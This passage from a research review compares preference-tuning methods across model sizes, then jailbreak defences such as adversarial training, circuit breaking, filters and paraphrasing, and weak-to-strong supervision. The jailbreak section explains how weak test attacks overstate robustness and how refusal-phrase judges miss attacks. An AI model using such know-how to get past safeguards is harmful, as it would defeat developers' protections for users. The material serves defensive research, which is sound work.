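The 7B runs used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, so both the model size and the training technique changed. To separate their effects, Li repeated three methods at 3B with LoRA. SFT scored 18.0%, DPO 16.0% and SimPO 6.9%, close to the results of full fine-tuning at 3B. Li concluded that size, not LoRA, drives the inversion. Full fine-tuning at 7B was beyond the available hardware, so that combination of size and technique was not tested.

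The 3B results are only weak evidence that LoRA makes no difference, because format failures dominate the scores at that size. Two of the three LoRA scores, for SFT and SimPO, also match those of the original full fine-tuning runs to two decimal places, and Li doesn't explain why.

The experiment does rule out the switch to LoRA as the sole cause of one reversal. With LoRA at both sizes, SFT beat SimPO by 11.1 points at 3B and lost to it by 9.4 at 7B. However, this pair's order at 7B depends more on the scorer than any other pair's. The order of SFT and DPO depends less on the scorer, but with LoRA at 3B they were only two points apart, and DPO's score varied by four points between two full fine-tuning runs.

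The learning rate is a further problem. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that the best rate for LoRA in its experiments was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in short runs. The company's *lora primer* warns that people often keep their old rate when they switch to LoRA. Li used 10⁻⁶ for both methods. If that rate suited full fine-tuning, it was too low for the 7B models, and SFT's gain of just 0.6 points over the untrained model is consistent with that. But DPO gained eight points at the same rate, so the rate was high enough to have some effect.

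Using the same learning rate for every method can favour one over another, even without LoRA. Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate differs between preference methods and strongly affects the results, so they searched four rates for each. With that tuning, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 in all four main setups, which used 7B and 8B models. *Learning Rate Matters* raises a similar concern about LoRA variants, whose reported gains often come from experiments with fixed or narrowly tuned settings.

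### Repeats that were copies

Li repeated many runs with different seeds and at first got identical scores because of a bug. The component that shuffles training data in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses seed 0 unless the program sets another, and Li's software never did. The repeats therefore saw the same examples in the same order and made the same updates. This is why several 0.5B and 7B scores have a spread of "±0.0", which does not measure variation between seeds.

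After fixing the bug, Li retrained the five fixed-data methods at 1.5B with three real seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, but some scores changed considerably. SimPO averaged 38.7%, down from 43.4% before the fix, and none of its new runs reached the old score. KTO's runs ranged from 48.9% to 53.2%. At 3B, the corrected results consist of two runs for DPO and one each for SFT, KTO and SimPO.

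The 7B runs were never repeated with the fix, so each 7B score is in effect a single run. The noise at that size is unknown, but the 1.5B results give a rough estimate. At 1.5B, DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points in a separate set of five runs, and SFT's had a standard deviation of 0.6 points in the corrected runs. If both vary as much at 7B, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. DPO's strict lead over SFT, 7.4 points, is about three times that standard deviation. Its lenient lead, 4.7 points, is only about twice that standard deviation, so chance in the two 7B runs could account for a fair part of it.

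### Other tests and other losses

Li also tested the 1.5B models on MATH, 5,000 harder competition problems that none of the training had used. The scores were 27.0% for SFT, 26.7% for SimPO, 26.6% for both KTO and SGRPO, and 26.5% for DPO. These are too close to rank, since the whole spread is 0.54 points and a single score near 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6. Li nonetheless describes the result as another inversion, because SimPO rises from last to second and SGRPO falls from first to fourth. SGRPO's 19-point lead over SimPO on GSM8K did disappear, but because of the change of test, with the model size held fixed.

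On three general benchmarks of science questions and common sense, the trained 1.5B models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, and the untrained model averaged 59.3%. At 7B, the averages were within a percentage point of each other. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. But the runs were short and the learning rate was low, so the models may have learned little beyond how to handle GSM8K prompts. Longer training might have produced larger differences between the methods on other tasks.

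A larger experiment at 1.5B compared DPO with 19 variants of its loss, using five seeds for each. Because so many comparisons would produce some apparent winners by chance, Li divided the usual 5% threshold by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026. No variant beat DPO's average of 49.8% by that standard, and only SimPO scored significantly worse, at 38.2%.

That doesn't show that the variants are equally good. ORPO averaged 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO (p = 0.013), and a variant called DPOP was 3.9 points above DPO (p = 0.019). An experiment in which a four-point lead fails the test could miss improvements that people would care about, despite the study's claim that it can detect effects of one point. For twelve of the twenty loss functions, all five runs also ended with exactly the same training loss, which suggests that the seed bug was still affecting at least some of them.

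ORPO's result fits a pattern, since its loss includes an SFT term and SFT was the best fixed-data method at 1.5B. Meng and colleagues found something similar with 7B and 8B models. Of their knowledge and reasoning tests, GSM8K showed the most variation between methods, and almost every preference method lowered GSM8K scores in at least one setup. ORPO was the exception, which they attributed largely to its SFT term. They also found that many DPO variants did no better than the original, even after tuning each one, which gives some independent support to Li's broader conclusion about new loss functions.

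### The reversal between SFT and DPO

DPO overtook SFT between 1.5B and 7B under both strict and lenient scoring. At 1.5B, SFT led by 5.3 points under strict scoring, averaged over the corrected runs, and by 5.8 under lenient scoring. At 7B, DPO led by 7.4 points under strict scoring and 4.7 under lenient scoring. IPO and KTO also overtook SFT under both scorers, although their lenient leads at 7B are under three points. SimPO rose from last to first only under strict scoring. The results therefore support Li's advice to test methods at the size one plans to use, but not the advice to prefer SimPO at 7B.

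The switch to LoRA or a difference in training data, rather than parameter count, may have reversed the order of SFT and DPO. At every size, SFT imitated GSM8K's reference solutions, while DPO learned from answers that models had written. Reference solutions could help a 1.5B model that often gets the arithmetic wrong but do little for a 7B model that, according to its developer, already solves more than nine in ten problems. If each model generated its own preference pairs, the quality of DPO's data would also have risen with size. Comparing DPO with fine-tuning each model on its own correct answers would show whether the training method or the data caused the reversal.

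## Adversarial training and jailbreak defences on small and large models

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a chat model do something its developer trained it to refuse. To test a defence, researchers attack the defended model and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of hostile inputs that make it fail. In the main scaling study, adversarial training lowered that rate at every model size tested. But hardly any studies have compared several defences at several sizes, so there is little evidence on whether the best defence for a small model is also the best for a large one.

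### How the defences work

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model, adds the attacked inputs to its training data with the correct responses, and trains it again. In symbols, the aim is to find weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ; x′, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the correct response, S(x) is the set of altered inputs an attacker could make from x, and L is the loss. Nobody can check every member of S(x), so a limited search approximates the maximum with the highest-loss input it finds. A stronger search finds harder examples but takes more compute.

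Latent adversarial training takes less compute because it perturbs the model's internal activations directly instead of searching for hostile text. The method is still developing. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tests a lighter version on classifiers and leaves open-ended generation to later work. Circuit breaking also acts on activations. As *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes it, the method trains small LoRA matrices to preserve activations from harmless examples and to make those from harmful examples orthogonal to their original direction.

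Prompt-based defences don't change the model's weights. A developer can add a reminder to refuse harmful requests, show the model an example of a refusal, or have a model paraphrase each message before answering it, to try to remove the wording that makes an attack work.

Filters are separate classifiers that check the user's messages, the model's answers or both. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduces the compute that filtering takes by running a more demanding classifier only on content that a lighter check has flagged.

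A weak test attack can make any of these defences look more robust than it is. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-tested circuit breaking with a stronger attack and concluded that the original evaluation may have overestimated the defence's robustness.

### Adversarial training from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied robustness across a much wider range of sizes than earlier work on language models. They turned ten Pythia models, from 7.6M to 11.6B parameters, into classifiers for six tasks: detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. They also trained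 Qwen2.5 classifiers of up to 14B on the first four tasks. For a seventh, generative task, they measured whether Qwen2.5 chat models of 0.5B to 14B refused harmful questions.

Classification is useful here because each input has a right answer, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked, and because even the smallest models do most of the tasks well. Howe and colleagues also counted only inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack, so that a lack of ability would not be mistaken for a lack of robustness.

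Without any defence, larger classifiers were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, a strong attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the 6.7B model was easier to attack than the 124M model, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Size seemed to help Qwen2.5 on two of its four classification tasks. Robustness rose steadily with size only on the generative task, which used chat models that had already had safety training.

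Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the Pythia classifiers and Qwen2.5 classifiers with up to 7B parameters. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. They strengthened the attack each round because a fixed attack soon stopped finding failures. To use similar compute at each size, they trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five.

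On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute. For example, if a 1B model needed eight rounds and a 10B model needed four (invented numbers), and each round took ten times as much compute on the larger model, the larger model would need half as many examples but five times as much compute. Which size is more efficient therefore depends on whether examples or compute is the scarcer resource.

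The same choice could affect a ranking of methods. Adversarial training takes more compute as the model it protects grows, whereas a filter of fixed size takes the same compute to train whatever model it protects. Adversarial training might therefore need less compute than a filter to reach a given success rate on small models but more on large ones. Howe and colleagues did not compare adversarial training with trained filters, so this is only a possibility.

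### Training on one attack and facing another

Developers rarely know which attacks their models will face, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained Pythia models on attacks not used in training.

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A weaker attack | Protection carried over about equally well at all sizes |
| Weak, with random text | Strong | Small models benefited more |
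| Strong | The same, with the hostile text moved slightly | Large models kept most of their protection, and small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving |
| Strong | The same, with the hostile text moved to the start | No size was reliably protected |

The second row matters most for choosing a method based on tests on small models. Training against random text takes much less compute than training against a strong attack. It reduced the strong attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less. Tests on small models alone would therefore overstate its benefit for large ones.

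Howe and colleagues suspect that small models simply learn to treat odd text at the end of a prompt as a warning sign, and that larger models need more sophisticated examples to improve. But the small models also started with almost no robustness, and reducing the attack success rate from 95% to 75% may be easier than making the same improvement from a lower starting rate.

Large models do better in the third row, so training that seems to protect a small model against only a narrow range of attacks may protect a large one against more. Together, the two rows suggest that experiments on small models can lead researchers to overrate training on weak attacks and underrate training on strong ones.

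### The attacker's compute and the defender's

Attackers can also spend more. For each model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute that the defender had spent on adversarial training, T, against the compute that an attacker would need to succeed 2% of the time, A. Both axes were logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

log A = log c + s log T, or A = c · Tˢ

where c is a constant for that model. With a slope of exactly 1, doubling T would double A, and the success rate would stay at 2% if both sides doubled their spending. All the measured slopes were below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling T would multiply A by only 2^0.5, or about 1.41. An attacker who also doubled their spending would then have more compute than they needed, and their success rate would rise above 2%.

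The slope describes what happens when attacker and defender both use more compute on a model of fixed size. Moving to a larger model shifts the whole line, and in these experiments the shift reduced the attacker's advantage. If that continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it, but this is a long extrapolation from classifiers and one form of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues note that latent methods find attacked examples with less compute and could change the slopes.

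Measuring attack success per unit of the attacker's compute can reverse the ranking of a defended and an undefended model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that, for four kinds of harm, including privacy violations and malware, attackers had more success per unit of compute against a model with safety training than against its base model. An average over all harms can hide such reversals.

### Robustness and size without a change of defence

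Model size would matter little to a ranking of defences if it affected every model equally, but the evidence on its effect is contradictory. *HarmBench* (2024) tested six model families at sizes from 7B to 70B with four kinds of attack and found no correlation between size and robustness within families. Robustness differed substantially between families, which *HarmBench* took as evidence that training data and procedures matter far more than size. If each family's training counts as one bundle of methods, this suggests that the ranking of the bundles was roughly stable across sizes, but it can't show which part of a bundle accounts for a family's robustness.

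The one exception was requests for copyrighted text, where attacks succeeded more often against the largest models. That may reflect ability more than weaker defences, because a model cannot reproduce a text it has not memorised.

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found that jailbreaks succeeded much less often on larger models. When harmful requests were placed inside published jailbreak prompts, the success rate in the Qwen2.5 family fell from 70.8% at 0.5B to 51.2% at 7B and 12.6% at 72B. In Llama models, it fell from 65.6% at 1B to 17.4% at 70B. However, Pal ran the small models locally with their weights compressed to 4 bits and reached the large ones through online services, so size may not be the only cause. By contrast, in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), attacks on DeepSeek models generally succeeded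 more often as the models grew.

Studies of filters also disagree, although they vary the size of the filter itself. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic trained filters of five sizes with the same settings and amount of data, and robustness rose consistently with size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested published filters and found the opposite in two families. Accuracy fell from 62.4% for the 2B version of ShieldGemma to 54.7% for the 9B version, and from 59.9% for the 1B version of LlamaGuard to 48.4% for the 8B version. Anthropic's experiment is the better test of size because it controlled the training, but the 2025 results are more useful to someone choosing among existing products, who can't assume that the larger one is better.

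Even that choice depends on the test prompts. The filter with the highest overall accuracy, an 8B version of Qwen3Guard, scored 57 points lower on new prompts than on public ones. A 5B Granite filter scored only about six points lower.

### Several defences on several models

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of latent adversarial training, circuit breaking and filters across several sizes of one model family. Howe and colleagues leave the scaling of other defences to future work. The gap may be partly due to how researchers choose models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) observes that jailbreak benchmarks usually select models for convenience, by precedent or to suit one experiment. It uses the most downloaded models in two size classes, which is reproducible but does not keep the model family fixed as size changes.

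In the broadest comparison of defences, *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences on 49 models against 19 attacks. Every defence lowered the average attack success rate, typically by a third to a half. Small open models benefited more than large commercial ones, and no defence was best on safety, cost and answer quality together. But the study did not test whether the ranking of the nine defences changed with model size. The commercial models also differed from the open ones in their safety training, so they didn't necessarily benefit less because of their size.

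Some of that difference also comes from measuring effects in percentage points. Halving a 20% success rate removes 10 points, while halving a 3% rate removes 1.5. One remedy is to compare log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Pal used this scale to measure how much more often requests succeeded inside a jailbreak prompt than on their own. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the rate rose from 11.8% to 70.8%, and for the largest from 1.8% to 12.6%. Those increases are 59.0 and 10.8 points, but 2.9 and 2.1 in log-odds. Measured in points, a defence can likewise seem to lose most of its effect on large models when it still cuts the odds of a successful jailbreak by a similar factor.

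*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) compared five defences on six models with 1B to 4B parameters. The same defence worked best on all six models: a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, read each answer and blocked harmful ones. Adding safety instructions to the prompt gave much less consistent results. Almost no attacks then succeeded against the 1.7B Qwen3 model, but about 39% did against the 3B Llama 3.2.

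One plausible reason for the difference is that the separate checker was the same whichever model it protected, whereas safety instructions work only if the protected model follows them. Defences that rely on the protected model may therefore be more likely to change rank as models grow. This study can't settle this, because it covers a narrow range of sizes and used different prompts for the defended and undefended models.

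Niloy and Rahaman (2026) report the most striking change in ranking, in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. They attacked seven models but tested defences on only two, with 20 prompts each. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 45 |
| Reminder to refuse | 10 | 5 |
| Keyword filter | 35 | 25 |
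| Filter for unusual text | 50 | 45 |
| Paraphrasing | 60 | 5 |

Paraphrasing tied for first place on Llama, where it lowered the attack success rate by 40 percentage points, and came last on Mistral, where it raised the rate by 10. Each prompt counts for five points, so the apparent harm to Mistral is only two extra successful attacks. The difference between the models is 50 points, with a standard error of roughly 20.

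Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the scoring is a serious problem. The automatic judge searched for set refusal phrases and missed many that contained curly apostrophes, most of them from Llama-3.1-8B. Across all 250 prompts, the attack success rate on Llama was 40.8% under this judge and 18.4% under one that assessed the content. Some of the attacks that paraphrasing seemed to stop may have failed even without it.

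Each model also paraphrased its own prompts, so Mistral may have just been worse at paraphrasing. Shen and colleagues used one 8B Llama model to paraphrase prompts for all 49 models and found paraphrasing among the more effective defences. The Mistral and Llama models compared here are almost the same size, so any real reversal would be between model families rather than model sizes.

Faulty judges generally make it harder to compare defences across model sizes. Shen and colleagues found that a judge based on refusal phrases barely agreed with language-model judges. In Pal's study, the automatic judge agreed least with a human on the models that failed most often, which were mostly the small ones. A defence might therefore appear to work better or worse as models grow only because the judge makes more mistakes on small models.

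The best version of a single defence can differ between models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied 220 examples of a refused attack that a developer could place before a user's prompt. They found the example that reduced attacks most for each of 23 models, then tried those examples on other models. An example worked less well the more the new model's answers differed from those of the model it had been chosen for. An example chosen for a model from the same provider worked no better than one chosen for a random model.

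When the 23 models used their own best examples, the share of harmless requests they answered fell from 73% to 41% according to one judge and from 68% to 47% according to another. The attack success rate does not capture this drop. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so a ranking of defences also needs a test on harmless requests.

### How much depends on the pretraining run

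Rankings can also change between two model sizes because of chance variation in pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this variation with 150 models of 1B parameters. They used 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two separate safety-training runs, with different seeds, on each pretrained model. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

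Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of models' failure rates across prompts. It was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models from runs on different data. Which jailbreaks work on a model therefore depends far more on the particular run than on the data. Repeating a run with its original seed did not reproduce its pattern of failures, because small differences in computation built up during training.

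The overall failure rate depended more on the data. The choice of dataset explained 49% of the variation between models, the pretraining run 32% and the seed of the safety training 19%. Even so, comparing two datasets using one model each put them in the opposite order to their six-model averages 23.4% of the time. A single model's failure rate estimated its dataset's average with a standard error of 3.4 points, so the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 4.9 points.

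Rankings of attacks were even less stable. The attack that worked best on one model also worked best on a model from another run in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the safety training had a new seed. When one attack led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, their order reversed on a model from a different run on the same data about a quarter of the time.

Chang and colleagues did not compare defences. Two defences on the same base model share its pretraining run, so subtracting one score from the other cancels some of the random variation between runs. Some will remain if the defences stop different attacks, because the attacks that matter most vary from run to run. Most model families offer only one pretraining run at each size. If two defences swapped ranks between a 1B and a 7B model, the cause could be the difference in size or chance differences between the two runs,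 and separating them would take several runs at each size. Chang and colleagues found similar variation between runs at 150M and 300M, but did not go above 1B because of the cost.

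## Learning from a weaker supervisor as the gap widens

In the comparisons so far, researchers could supply training data they had reason to trust. They may not be able to do this for models that know more than they do, so they study that situation by having a small model teach a larger one. One method for this, the auxiliary confidence loss, did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small and far better when the student was much stronger than its teacher. This is the closest known case of a ranking reversing as the capability gap widens, although the experiment also varied other things.

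### One model labels and another learns

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels for half of a dataset. The supervisor then labels the other half, making some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels. They also train another copy of the larger model on true labels, and its score serves as a ceiling. The student can beat its supervisor because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task it is.

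The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, and one that did as well as if it had been trained on true labels would have a PGR of 1.

PGR becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the weak score. An error of one point in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is 2 points. For a single pair of models, two methods always rank in the same order by PGR as by accuracy, because their PGRs have the same denominator. But averaging over datasets can change the order, as these invented numbers show.

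| Dataset | Weak | Ceiling | Method A | Method B | PGR of A | PGR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Second | 78 | 80 | 78 | 79 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Average | 69 | 80 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Method A has the higher average accuracy, but method B has the higher average performance gap recovered (PGR), because one point of accuracy on the second dataset changes PGR as much as ten points on the first. Burns and colleagues report medians across language datasets, which limits the influence of datasets like the second.

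PGR can also fall while students improve. Suppose a supervisor scores 40% and its student scores 50% against a ceiling of 60%, for a PGR of 0.5. If, with the same supervisor, a larger student scores 60% against a ceiling of 90%, it is more accurate, but its PGR is only 0.4.

### A weaker teacher or a stronger student

Burns and colleagues first tried plain training, in which the student just learns from the weak labels. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The tasks were 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, but the margin varied widely.

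The capability gap widens when the teacher gets worse or the student gets better, and these changes did not always affect PGR the same way.

| Task | Weaker teacher, same student | Stronger student, same teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | PGR falls | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | PGR falls | PGR falls |

On the language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess, students could recover more than 40% when the gap was small, but close to none with the smallest teachers. In reward modelling, they typically recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%, even when the gap in compute was fairly small.

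Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, isolated the effect of a weaker teacher in image recognition. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 network, and the student was a much more capable modern vision model. They trained AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time, which varied the teacher's quality without changing either model's parameter count. PGR fell steadily as the teacher got worse, which matches the results for language and chess.

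The rise in PGR with student size on language tasks is more surprising, because larger students have more capacity to copy their teacher's mistakes, yet they copied fewer. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last. Their students had not learned to imitate small models in pretraining, but future models will have trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may easily reproduce human errors.

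In the chess experiments, some students with very weak teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning. Their PGR could still be positive, because the formula compares a student with its teacher and its ceiling, and doesn't include the model's score before fine-tuning.

### How the confidence loss works

Plain training rewards a student for agreeing with its teacher even when the teacher is wrong. The auxiliary confidence loss also rewards the student for standing by its own answers. For a question with two possible labels, it is

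Loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

Here f is the probability the student gives to "true", w is the teacher's probability, and h is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student puts less probability on the target. Training with this formula is equivalent to training on a single blended label, (1 − α)w + αh.

Suppose the teacher gives "true" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.3. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less sure but keeps its answer. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.825, so the student becomes slightly surer.

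Two further details keep the student from just confirming its own first guesses. Burns and colleagues raise α from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student starts by learning from the teacher. They also set the rounding threshold so that half of the student's predictions in each batch become 1 and half become 0, which suits their datasets, whose two labels they had balanced. Related confidence losses did badly on data with very unbalanced labels.

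### Does the order reverse along the gap?

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. On individual datasets, it helped little or did harm in some cases, including those with a small gap between teacher and student.

A simple calculation shows why the gap should matter. When two models disagree about a true-or-false question, exactly one of them is right. If the student's accuracy is s, the teacher's is w and they disagree on a share d of questions, the student is right in

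1/2 + (s − w) / 2d

of the disagreements. A student with 90% accuracy that disagrees with a 60% teacher on 40% of questions is right in 87.5% of those cases, so strengthening its own answers helps a great deal. A 65% student that disagrees with the same teacher on 25% of questions is right in only 60% of them. If the student is temporarily worse than its teacher, say at 55%, the share drops to 40%, and the loss reinforces more errors than it prevents.

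Small students may spend more of their training than large ones with few good answers of their own to keep, because they have not yet learned the task. Burns and colleagues found that most of their models did poorly on language tasks when given only a prompt, and that the largest did far better.

Their measurements of imitation support this explanation when the gap is large. The confidence loss made students copy fewer of their teachers' mistakes and reduced the damage from training for too long. Across large gaps, stopping at the best point according to the true labels rather than the weak ones would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points with plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

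This is a rank reversal only if the method really does worse with small students. Its advantage at the widest gap is very large, but "slightly worse" with small students could be a small real loss or a tie.

Another problem is that Burns and colleagues used a maximum α of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others. As the blended labels above show, this difference can determine whether a student becomes more or less sure of an answer that its teacher rejects. Some of the improvement with student size may therefore come from the higher α. Running both values at every size would separate the effect of α from that of size, and might also show that small students do better with an α below 0.5.

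Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and a subset of eight datasets, holding out the full GPT-4 model and most of the datasets. The large gain is therefore unlikely to come from tuning the method to the largest student.

### Smaller steps, more teachers and prompts

Bootstrapping splits a wide gap into smaller steps. The smallest model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises a larger one still, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess with two intermediate models, and it beat plain training, especially with the larger students. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. This fits the results of plain training, where chess was the task on which stronger students clearly recovered less of the gap.

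Liu and Alahi narrowed the gap by replacing one general teacher with up to eight specialists, each covering some of the image categories. Their method assigns each image to the specialist whose label best matches the student's current prediction, then discards labels where the two disagree too much. With eight specialists, it improved PGR by more than 15% over a single teacher. But part of that gain comes from better supervision rather than a better way of learning from it, because eight specialists have more combined knowledge than one generalist. The comparison also used only one wide gap, so it doesn't show whether specialists would be worth using with a stronger teacher.

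Burns and colleagues also tried putting five examples with the teacher's labels in the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. On seven language datasets, prompting worked worse than plain fine-tuning for small students but matched or beat it for the largest ones. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting.

They suspect that their set-up overstates how well prompting works. Pretraining data probably contains questions much like those in the tests, so a prompt may be enough to bring out answers that a model has already seen in some form. Knowledge that goes beyond what people have written down could be harder to bring out with a prompt. If so, prompting's lead over plain fine-tuning in the largest models might not extend to tasks that people cannot do.

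No method was best on every task. The confidence loss worked best for language tasks, and bootstrapping worked best for chess. For reward modelling, the best choice was an extra round of ordinary text prediction on the ChatGPT conversations, which raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. A researcher who chose a method by testing on chess puzzles would have chosen the wrong one for reward modelling, whatever the model sizes.

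### The confidence loss in open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments in 2024 with a 0.5B Qwen model as the teacher and an 8B Llama model as the student. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random true example above a random false one. It left out four of its 25 datasets because teacher, student and ceiling all had nearly perfect scores on them, which would have made PGR meaningless.

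The student beat its teacher on all 21 remaining datasets. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of them, but the average improvement was not statistically significant in two tests that account for the size of each difference (p = 0.135 and 0.079). If neither loss were better, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so the confidence loss may well help on most datasets, but by amounts too small and uneven to be sure of.

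This result neither confirms nor contradicts the gain that Burns and colleagues saw at wide gaps, because EleutherAI tested a much narrower one. EleutherAI's rough estimate is that compute grows with the square of the parameter count, which would mean its student used about 250 times as much compute as its teacher. The widest gap in the original study was a factor of around ten million. When EleutherAI checked the original curves at a gap matching its own, the confidence loss made little difference there too.

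The researchers also tried relabelling the data with the trained student, two other losses, and several ways of using the student's activations to filter or replace labels. None consistently improved results, and the activation methods mostly did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. The researchers cautioned that these negative results might not hold for larger models, and cited the confidence loss as an example.

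*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tested the confidence loss on open-ended instructions, within each of two model families and between them. The table shows the average of four win rates against a reference model, in percent. All the students had already learned to follow instructions.

| Training of the student | Qwen 3B to Qwen 7B | Llama 3B to Llama 8B | Llama 3B to Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B to Llama 8B |
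|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Plain | 23.4 | 14.1 | 23.4 | 14.4 |
| Confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 16.4 |
| Contrastive method | 52.7 | 41.6 | 51.7 | 42.8 |

The confidence loss beat plain training by about two points in every column, so the two methods ranked the same across model families at this gap. It would still have been a poor choice, because both methods left the student about ten points or more below where it started. The Qwen student that learned from a 3B teacher scored 23.4, close to the teacher's 22.8. Burns and colleagues designed the loss for questions with a few possible labels, and it may work less well on free text.

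A better teacher mattered more than the confidence loss. When the 3B teacher had first gone through preference training, students given plain training scored 35.9 and 27.2 within their own families, slightly above their starting points.

### A contrastive method at several gaps

The contrastive method in the last row uses two versions of the teacher, from before and after preference training, and writes answers that emphasise what the training changed. In the Qwen experiments, it scores each possible next token as

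½ log(p_after / p_before) + ½ log p_after

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the two versions give it. Suppose preference training raised one token from 10% to 30% and lowered another from 50% to 40%. The first scores −0.05 and the second −0.57, so the method picks the first, although the trained teacher still thinks the second more likely. A cut-off removes tokens that the trained teacher considers very unlikely. The student learns from the resulting answers by SFT, then by DPO with its own answers as the rejected ones.

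The method's gains were larger when a 7B model taught another 7B model than when a 1.5B model taught a 7B one. This agrees with the finding that weaker teachers are less useful, although the two 7B models don't differ in size. Gains were also larger with a 3B teacher and a 7B student than with a 1.5B teacher and a 3B student, which the study attributes to the stronger student. The teacher was stronger too, so either could be responsible. The competing methods were tested only with 3B teachers and 7B or 8B students, so we don't know whether the contrastive method's lead over them shrinks as the teacher gets weaker.

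A larger model is not always more capable than a smaller one. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model specialised in maths taught a larger general one. On a test of graduate-level science, the "weak" teacher was the more capable model, scoring 51.8 against the student's 38.9 before training. Ordinary distillation raised the student's score to 54.4, and the study's own method raised it to 56.5. On an instruction-following test, the two models began level. The student's score fell from 26.3 to 25.9 with ordinary distillation but rose to 27.0 with the study's method.

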